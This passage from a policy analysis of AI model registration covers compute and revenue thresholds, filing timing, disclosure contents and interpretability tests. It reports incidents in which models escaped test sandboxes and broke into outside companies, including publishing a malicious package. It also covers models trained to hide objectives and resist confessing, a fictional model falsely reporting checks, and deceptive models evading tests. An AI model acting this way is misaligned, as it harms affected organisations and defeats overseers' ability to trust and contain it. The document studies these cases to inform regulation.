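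A spending threshold can also miss capable models, since better methods save money as well as compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $1 billion threshold for compute spending would have missed Anthropic in 2023. At the 2026 rate, the company would cross it in under two weeks, but a newcomer that reached the same capability cheaply could stay below it.

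Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it to tax authorities. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and New York uses the same amount. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a revenue test misses a company that has raised billions from investors and hasn't yet sold anything.

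Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developers either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026).

The company conditions also partly answer an objection from the technology investor David Sacks. After Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026, Sacks warned that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about a compute threshold alone, since 10^25 operations become cheaper every year. With the June conditions added, a startup could cross the threshold and have no obligations until it had also become a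 very large business.

A register that uses a company trigger also needs a rule for which models to include, because the trigger only identifies who has to file. The simplest rule would be for a covered company to submit a short entry for each general-purpose model it plans to use or release, with a full filing for those that are large or score highly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

A registration threshold can still miss an unusual model from a small developer. Letting an official designate individual models, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, helps because the government can act on a surprising test result without lowering the threshold for everyone. But officials can only designate models they know about, and the power to single out one company is easy to abuse. A legislature should require the official to publish reasons for each designation and give the developer a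 quick appeal.

### Models built from other models

Many new models are built from old ones, which makes it harder to determine how much compute went into them. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways a developer could make a model more capable while staying below a compute threshold, and proposed an adjustment for each. When they wrote, the main US rule was still President Biden's executive order.

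Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on selected data. In experiments, performance rose by about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, so the proposed rule would count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15%. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.5 × 10^25 would be over that share, and its total would be 1.05 × 10^26. But the 15% rule is less suitable now. If later training makes up 10 to 20% of the total, it equals about 11 to 25% of the initial training, so ordinary models would fall on both sides of the rule. Counting all later training is simpler, and the EU's Act already refers to the "cumulative" amount.

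In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". One proposal is to allow for a saving in training compute of up to about tenfold. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could then count as 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The regulator would need to know that the developer had used a teacher, and which one, but a developer that copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose it.

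Model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, saves between 20 and 76% of the compute. That range is too wide for a legal formula. An expanded model that used 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 5 × 10^25 at the low end and about 1.7 × 10^26 at the high end, so if the threshold were 10^26, the choice of estimate would decide whether the developer had to register it.

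Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing during use can make up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. Customers may choose to use that extra computing long after the model is registered, so it makes little sense to add it to the model's total. A regulator would do better to base the registration threshold on how the model performs when testers give it plenty of time.

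Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their numbers come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Putting any of them into a statute would be risky.

 It is safer for the statute to say that reused compute counts and to let the regulator set the rates.

Systems that combine models are harder still. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful model that can act independently but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, working alongside a weaker one that has it. Neither would be alarming alone, and their total compute wouldn't reveal the problem. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative" of that model, which helps only if one of the parts was already covered. For other combinations, the law would have to let the regulator designate the whole system.

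### The numbers so far and how to change them

| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | The Commission can amend it by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
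| Biden executive order (repealed) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The Secretary of Commerce was to define the conditions |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 costing over $10 million | None | A state agency would have updated it from 2027 |
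| 2024 Senate bill (lapsed) | More than 10^26 operations, for a general-purpose model or one designed for certain dangerous fields | None | The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Not part of the reported thresholds |
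| McKernon and colleagues | 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens or 10^12 active parameters; 10^23 operations in high-risk fields | None | Continual revision |

Updates can be slow in California because the legislature must pass any change to which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make such changes by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the first report by 1 January 2027. If the legislature then takes a year to pass a change, the compute needed for a given capability may have fallen sixfold in the meantime. Under the two-year cycle in the 2024 Senate bill, it could fall 36-fold before Congress received a recommendation.

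Legislators have a reason to keep this power, since whoever moves the line decides which companies the law applies to. A reasonable compromise is for the legislature to set the purpose and the outer limits, and for the regulator to move the number within them. The procedure could run as follows:

1. **Set a reference capability.** The statute names a level of performance on dangerous tasks at which a model needs review. It also sets limits for the compute line, for example between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.
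2. **Collect the real figures.** Every company above the revenue or spending test reports the compute and test results of all its recent general-purpose models each year, including those below the line.
3. **Find the cheapest model that qualifies.** The regulator looks for the least compute with which any developer has reached the reference capability, and sets the new line at half that amount to allow for further gains.
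4. **Publish the change.** The regulator gives its reasons and estimates how many models the new line will cover. The line takes effect after 60 days unless the legislature objects.
5. **Deal with exceptions.** Between reviews, an official can designate a model below the line or release a plainly harmless one from full review, with reasons and a right of appeal.

If the reference capability first took 10^26 operations and a developer later reached it with 2 × 10^25, the registration threshold would move to 10^25 at the next review. If that brought in more models than the staff could examine, the regulator could keep the lower threshold and use the test results to decide which models to examine first.

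## Deciding when developers file and what they disclose

Most of the laws and bills described so far tie their main checks to a model's release, which is too late to prevent some of the harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

### What a hold can prevent at each point

A law could require a filing at any of five points, or at several of them.

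| Filing point | What the developer can report | What a hold can still prevent | What it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security measures and predictions | The model's existence, and so its theft or misuse | Nothing |
| During training | Tests of partly trained versions, and any incidents | Further gains in ability | Harm from earlier versions, or their theft |
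| Before internal deployment | Results of tests in a sealed environment | Use of the model in the company's own systems and research | Harm during training and early tests |
| Before external deployment | Nearly complete test results and experience of internal use | Misuse by the public, and publication of the parameters | Harm from internal use |
| After a material change | Differences from the registered version | The spread of the changed version | Harm from the version already in use |

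McKernon and colleagues choose the fourth point, before public release. They argue that earlier filings would be less reliable because a developer can't yet report what the model can do or how much compute its later training will take. Developers would also have to file for many models they never release. GPT-3, for example, was originally a family of eight models, and OpenAI released only some of them.

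The paper's own precedents suggest an earlier filing date. US regulators require registration of a new drug before clinical trials, of a pesticide before manufacturing, and of a nuclear plant from the design phase. The paper concedes that a model can do harm before release if its developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals it. It says governments should eventually be able to see into development, but considers that too demanding for a first register.

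### Break-ins during training and testing

OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May, when copies of a model that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, copies taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers.

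A filing duty tied to release would never have applied to this model. A duty to report incidents during training might have helped, since the first unintended internet access came on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. But one team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The people preparing a filing can only report what they know, so the law should make a named officer responsible for collecting such observations from every team.

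OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

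In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what the developer intends. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident, from January, and concluded instead that the models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. An incident report filed in July would have been honest but partly wrong, so a law should require an early report and then a correction.

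Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' servers in May, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

The same outside firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic attributes its case to a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Irregular wasn't solely to blame. Still, if filings had named each developer's testing firm, a regulator that learned of one faulty test could have warned the firm's other clients.

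Government testers can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A regulator that tests models before deciding on their release would need to meet the same containment rules as developers.

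### Whether the European exemption covers such tests

The EU's AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports a dispute over how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment. The European Commission says internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market. It plans to decide case by case.

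Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says this is too uncertain and that the Act needs updating if the exemption covers such incidents. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

The exclusion of real-world testing supports Uuk's argument, although a developer could answer that it planned a sealed test and had an accident. Even if Uuk is right, his argument applies only after the model has escaped. It might let the Commission punish the developer, but it gives officials no reason to check the containment beforehand. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

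A new registration law could avoid the argument by leaving the market out of its definition. The duty to register could begin when a model is first able to run software or use a network, whether in training, testing or daily work.

### A short filing before the first risky test

A developer needs test results to know what to put in the filing, so it can't file in full before testing. The solution is to file in two parts, with a short containment filing before testing and the full filing afterward, before the developer's staff begin to rely on the model.

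The containment filing would answer a few questions:

- What keeps the model away from outside systems, and who has checked that it works?
- Which of the usual safeguards has the developer switched off for the test?
- Who is watching while the model runs, and how can they stop it?
- Which outside firm built or will run the test?

Anthropic thinks checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped it find the problem sooner. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene, which a regulator reading the results a month later could not have done.

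To keep paperwork light, a developer could file once for a testing environment and use the same entry for every model it tests there, as long as the environment doesn't change. Testing could start as soon as the filing was complete, so the regulator would need the power to stop tests if the answers were missing or false. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for something similar at the federal level, including containment requirements and disclosure duties for tests of frontier models.

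The full filing before internal deployment matters because, once deployed, the model may write much of the company's software or help train its successor, and a mistake can spread through both before any customer sees the model. A hold at that point would set the developer back more than a delayed launch would, because rivals could be using their own models for research in the meantime. It should therefore be shorter than a hold before release, and the developer should be able to continue small trials in a sealed environment during it.

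Hadfield leaves open whether the law should also cover a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use. She noted that such models were then well below her threshold. OpenAI now expects open models to soon match the abilities of the model behind its incident, which makes the question more urgent. The business shouldn't have to prepare a full filing for a model it didn't build, but the law could reasonably require it to check that the model is registered.

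### What a filing contains

McKernon and colleagues propose the most detailed list of disclosures. Only some of the items help a regulator judge whether the developer understands its model.

| Item | What the developer reports | Does it bear on understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, contacts, a unique name for each version, release date | No |
| Openness | The licence, and whether the public can obtain the parameters, code or data | No, but it shows whether a recall could work |
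| Size and compute | Total and active parameters; operations used in all stages of training | No |
| Training data | Number of tokens and types of data, such as text or biological data | Slightly; the types suggest which dangers to test for |
| Architecture | The general design, the number and kinds of layers, any major innovations | Slightly; it describes the structure without explaining the behaviour |
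| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | No |
| Security | Protection of the parameters, data and code | No |
| Tests | Methods, scores, successful attacks on safeguards, unintended behaviour | Yes |
| Functions | Intended uses, and other major uses found during development | Partly |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release, and what triggers a response | Partly; it shows what the developer expects to go wrong |

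Even the entry on tests has a large gap, because the developer only has to report the tests it chose to run.

A law that made release depend on understanding the model would require the developer to disclose four more items: the predictions it made before testing and how they turned out, the behaviour it has seen but can't explain, its reasons for thinking the tests might be misleading, and any incidents in training or testing. A fixed list would also save time. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and had to send formal requests for more.

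McKernon and colleagues would accept figures for total parameters and compute within 10% of the true value, and token counts within 5%. Those margins are reasonable for describing a model, but they cause a problem near a legal threshold. A model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations could appear in the register at 9.5 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. The tolerance should apply to honest mistakes in the filing, but whether a developer has to file at all should depend on the true figure.

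### Model families and twice-yearly updates

Developers often release many versions of a model, and a full filing for each would overwhelm both them and the regulator. McKernon and colleagues adapt a rule from US drug regulation, which lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength. An AI developer would register a family of models and describe the family's most capable member on each measure, such as size or compute. It would submit only a name for each lesser version.

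A developer would be tempted to put all its models into one family, so the paper proposes that all members of a family meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. If one version becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, every version in the family must have it. This gives the developer a good reason to put an ordinary chatbot and a model built for security research in separate families.

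The developer would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but according to the paper, these would be too burdensome, and a yearly report would be out of date before the next one arrived. Even six months is a long gap, because if efficiency rose sixfold a year, the same amount of compute could do about 2.4 times as much by the next update.

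The rule that a 20% increase requires a full filing has two further weaknesses. The first comes from the 10% tolerance. If a developer overstates its first model's compute by 10% and understates its second model's by 10%, the true figure can rise by 46% while the reported figure rises by just under 20%.

The other problem is that the law compares each new version with the most capable one so far. If that can be a version for which the developer submitted only a name, five successive increases of 19% would multiply the compute by about 2.4 without a full filing. The law should instead compare each version with the last one that had a full filing.

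### A proposed test of material change

Besides a model's size, a developer may change the model's parameters, its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), its tools, or the safeguards around it, as often as every week. Any of these changes can matter. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked three of its four incidents, so the same parameters can be much more dangerous with the filters off.

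The law should therefore register a model together with its tools and safeguards. The following test is a proposal, and doesn't come from an existing law. A change would be material, and require a new filing before release, if any of these were true:

1. **Ability.** The model's score on a fixed set of dangerous tasks rises above that of the last fully filed version by more than the normal variation between repeated runs.
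2. **Reach.** The model can affect something it couldn't before, such as the live internet, payments or industrial equipment, or the developer publishes its parameters.
3. **Safeguards.** The developer removes or weakens a protection that the filing relied on.
4. **Behaviour.** New evidence contradicts something important in the filing.

The developer would record every other change in a log that the regulator could inspect. It could make safety repairs immediately and report them within three days. The registered version would normally stay available while the regulator examined a new one. If new evidence undermined the registered version, the developer would have to correct the filing at once, and the regulator could consider suspending the model.

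Suppose the developer of an invented model called Heron 2 plans five changes in one week:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A new system prompt makes answers shorter, and test scores stay level | Entry in the log |
| A new filter blocks a recently discovered way of getting advice on weapons | Immediate release, with a report within three days |
| The model can now browse the live internet and fill in forms | New filing, because its reach has grown |
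| Further training raises its score on hacking tasks from 31% to 44%, when repeated runs normally differ by three points | New filing, because its ability has grown |
| The developer switches off the hacking filter for trusted security firms | New filing, because a safeguard is weaker |

This criterion depends on tests the developer runs itself, so a change in behaviour that nobody measures would be treated as routine. The experiment in which training on insecure code led a model to recommend a hitman shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The fixed tests should therefore include a broad sample of ordinary conversations, and the regulator should replace some of the questions each time.

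Hadfield also points out that someone testing a model through the developer's API can't easily tell whether the developer later modified it, or which model answered a given request. The register could store a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. An inspector with access to the developer's computers could then confirm that the model on sale is the one in the filing.

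### Who can read it

McKernon and colleagues would let only approved officials read the filings, though the public could search online to see whether a model is registered. Hadfield also favours confidentiality and compares filings to tax records, which the government can use without making a company's affairs public.

Trade secrets are one reason for this. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work and might encourage others to race to catch up. Some test results are also dangerous because they show which attacks get past a model's safeguards.

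Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI published its account, and might have started much later if OpenAI had told only a regulator. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes that officials miss. Less public scrutiny is a weakness when the regulator can block products, although McKernon and colleagues count it as an advantage of a confidential register because it makes the register easier to set up.

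A confidential register would also be a target for theft, because it would hold secrets from every leading developer in one place. One successful attack could reveal more than a break-in at any single company. McKernon and colleagues recount that in 2015 attackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. Their proposed register would limit the damage from a breach by leaving out data centre locations and asking for too little about a model's architecture to let anyone copy it.

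The stronger version of registration needs more evidence than that, but the register doesn't have to store all of it. The public could see each model's name, status, permitted tools and a summary of any incidents. Officials could keep the technical description and main test results in the register, and read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. The developer would have to preserve that material unchanged, and a digital fingerprint in the register would show whether it had been altered. On-site review is slower and gives the developer some control over access, which strengthens the case for copying the SEC's rule on obstruction.

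### A sample filing

Here is what the full filing for Heron 2 might look like before its release. Its developer, Calder Labs, is also invented.

| Item | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Calder Labs; the head of safety signs the filing | Public |
| Model | Heron 2.0, first of its family; fingerprint attached | Public |
| Dates | Internal use since 1 March 2027; release planned for 14 June 2027 | Officials until release |
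| Openness | Parameters, code and data all closed | Public |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active | Officials |
| Training | 30 trillion tokens; 3.6 × 10^25 operations at first and 0.9 × 10^25 later, 4.5 × 10^25 in total | Officials |
| Tools | Runs code in a sealed environment; no live internet | Public |
| Safeguards | Filters for weapons and hacking; a live monitor that can stop a task | Public in outline |
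| Security | Two people must approve any copying of the parameters | Officials |
| Hacking tests | Solved 31% of tasks; Calder had predicted 20 to 35% | Officials; full records at Calder |
| Biology tests | Solved 22% of tasks; Calder had predicted 5 to 10% and can't explain the difference | Officials; full records at Calder |
| Unexplained behaviour | In 14 of 2,000 runs, the model reported a check it hadn't done; Calder tested two explanations and both failed | Officials; public summary |
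| Limits of the tests | In 6% of runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test | Officials |
| Incidents | A test machine had an open internet connection for 40 minutes on 9 February; the model didn't use it | Public summary |
| Monitoring | Daily review of blocked requests; a serious incident stops the affected service | Officials |
| Next update | 14 December 2027, or before any material change | Public |

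A filing that only identified the model and gave its size would give a regulator no reason for concern. The reasons for concern are the biology result and the checks that Heron 2 falsely reported, and Calder could probably have left out the false reports without anyone noticing for months. The penalty for hiding such a finding therefore has to be worse for the developer than the delay that disclosing it might cause.

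## Defining adequate understanding of a model

Calder Labs, the fictional developer of Heron 2, can't explain why its model did so well on biology tests. A law that requires developers to understand a model before releasing it has to define what counts as an explanation. Calder might identify the parts of the network that produce the answers, predict the model's scores on new questions, show that the model stays below some level of danger, or find the training data from which it learned the biology. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it might know exactly which data gave the model a skill but be unable to predict how the model will use that skill.

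### Four kinds of understanding and a test for each

| Kind | What the developer has to show | How it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which internal parts produce a behaviour | It predicts what altering those parts will do, and altering random parts doesn't have the same effect |
| Prediction | What the model will do on new inputs | It seals its forecasts before testing, and they beat those of an outsider who has seen only the model's past outputs |
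| Bound | What the model won't do, or will do only rarely | Outside attackers can't push the model past the stated limit, and the developer's search method finds nearly all the flaws that others planted in copies |
| Origin | Which data or training steps caused a behaviour | It removes or corrects them and retrains, and the behaviour disappears |

No law yet uses these proposed tests. Several adapt ideas that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023).

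Hubinger thinks behavioural tests can measure what a model can do, but he doubts that they can rule out deception. A deceptive model would be trying to pass, so the tester would face a capable adversary. Catching such a model may be harder than training one that isn't deceptive. If a law treated a good test result as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to try to train models that aren't deceptive.

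Hubinger would evaluate developers on whether they know what sort of model they have trained and why it turned out that way. This requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside it. Developers could use any method that produced real understanding. Hubinger concedes that nobody knows what would prove understanding, and he finds faults in every test he considers.

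### How researchers look inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These hold what the model has computed about the text so far. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and how they lead to the model's output.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a short history of interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Researchers began by studying individual neurons, the units of a network, and found some in image models that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

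To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary it learns during training. Many of these entries, called features, match something a person would recognise, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

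Features that affect one another form a circuit. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin". Researchers can test such an account by changing the model's activity as it runs, for example by strengthening or weakening a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

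A newer method translates activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as follows:

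score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstruction score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The systems in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* scored 0.6 to 0.8. The paper uses reconstruction as a substitute for a direct check because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

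The researchers also used the method to try to change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, before Claude wrote the second, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

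### What a mechanism account leaves out

The couplet shows how a developer could explain a mechanism to a regulator, and how the regulator could score the explanation. The developer would name the internal cause of a behaviour and predict what will happen when someone alters it. The regulator would choose the behaviours, so that the developer couldn't submit only its successes. The rabbit edit would fail if the pass mark were 80%.

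Few behaviours have been explained even that well. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that tracing circuits in Claude Haiku 3.5 gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Written descriptions are easier to produce, but they often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the method produced a description that named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. A regulator can read the text to check a claim about it, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's intentions.

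A reconstruction score covers only one layer of a model, and whatever the reconstruction misses could be important, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the developer understands 70% of the model. In an experiment on a model with a hidden motive, descriptions taken from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, but those from two-thirds of the way through didn't. A developer that chose the layer could miss a problem by accident or avoid finding it on purpose.

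In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that a complete account had proven difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of incidents and monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words.

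The monitoring is becoming more urgent because developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already runs monitors that use text translations of activations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A statute requiring a complete account of a model's mechanism would therefore mandate work that two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

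Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one old image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the size and training data unchanged, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them. He believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

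testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their secret designs. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also leave open what billions of them do together. Still, if Cammarata is right, a demand for mechanisms could become realistic quite soon. That is a reason to let the regulator raise the standard over time instead of fixing it in the statute.

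### Finding flaws that someone else planted

Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research, proposed testing the field's tools with an auditing game, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his hope that success in the game would carry over to real problems.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional research paper. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training, and the paper listed 52 preferences they supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

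Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, with no access to its internals or training data. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could translate activations into text were able to find the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. But the translations didn't help them find significantly more of the individual quirks, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help at all.

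Testing a method on one model with one flaw can't show how often it works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

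The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many text openings and had the target model continue them. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals did worse than this tool, and one that tried to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

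A developer can therefore pass a planted-flaw test without understanding any mechanism. Hubinger similarly criticizes auditing games for measuring the quality of tools rather than how well anyone understands a particular model. Test results are more useful for judging a claim that a model has no serious hidden flaw, because they roughly indicate how much a search would miss.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden flaw, and a search finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. It catches 58 flawed models and clears the other 942, of which 42 (4.5%) are dangerous. If the search found 95% of flaws, only about 0.6% of the cleared models would be dangerous.

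These figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded up to 86.6% of the time when researchers planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when they trained the model on examples of the behaviour and used the stronger training against confessing to it. A developer that planted its own flaws could choose ones that are easy to find, so outsiders should plant them, using several methods.

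### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short function that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the old names had apparently caused most of the errors.

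The researchers automated investigations of this kind, which cost $1 to $2 each. They then gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders and translations of activations into text.

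None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the main models under study, and this was true of predictors from all three companies. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. For translations into text, only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered contained an explicit statement that one caused the other.

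Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because narrow training leaves a trace, such as an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. An ordinary behaviour often depends on something already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. Their experiment was limited to predictors that could read activations but not alter them, and to behaviours whose causes could be revealed by editing the prompt. Interpretability may work better where no such edit exists.

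Regulators could use the experiment as an inexpensive test of a developer's understanding. They could choose the prompts and edits, collect the developer's sealed forecasts, and run the model. But a developer might score well because it has experience with similar behaviour, not because it understands the model. Hubinger points out that a developer could train a second, similar model and watch what it does. He also doubts that skill at forecasting ordinary tasks carries over to the most important case, a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, because nobody can safely test that case in advance.

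A second experiment by the same researchers partly supports this objection. They trained models on the results of earlier investigations, and the models became much better at predicting their own responses. But a different model trained on the same results predicted those responses equally well. The improvement apparently came from training on past behaviour, and there was no sign that a model had special knowledge of its own workings.

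Sealed forecasts also need a scoring rule, because otherwise a developer could always be right by predicting that every result will fall between 0 and 100%. One standard rule penalizes both wide ranges and misses. For ranges that the developer expects to contain the result 90% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it.

In its filing for Heron 2, Calder predicted that the model would score 20 to 35% on hacking, and it scored 31%. Calder predicted 5 to 10% on biology, and the model scored 22%. An outsider who knew only the scores of earlier models might have predicted 15 to 40% on hacking and 5 to 30% on biology.

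| Forecaster | Hacking penalty | Biology penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 15 | 5 + (20 × 12) = 245 | 260 |
| Outsider | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Someone who predicts 0 to 100% both times | 100 | 100 | 200 |

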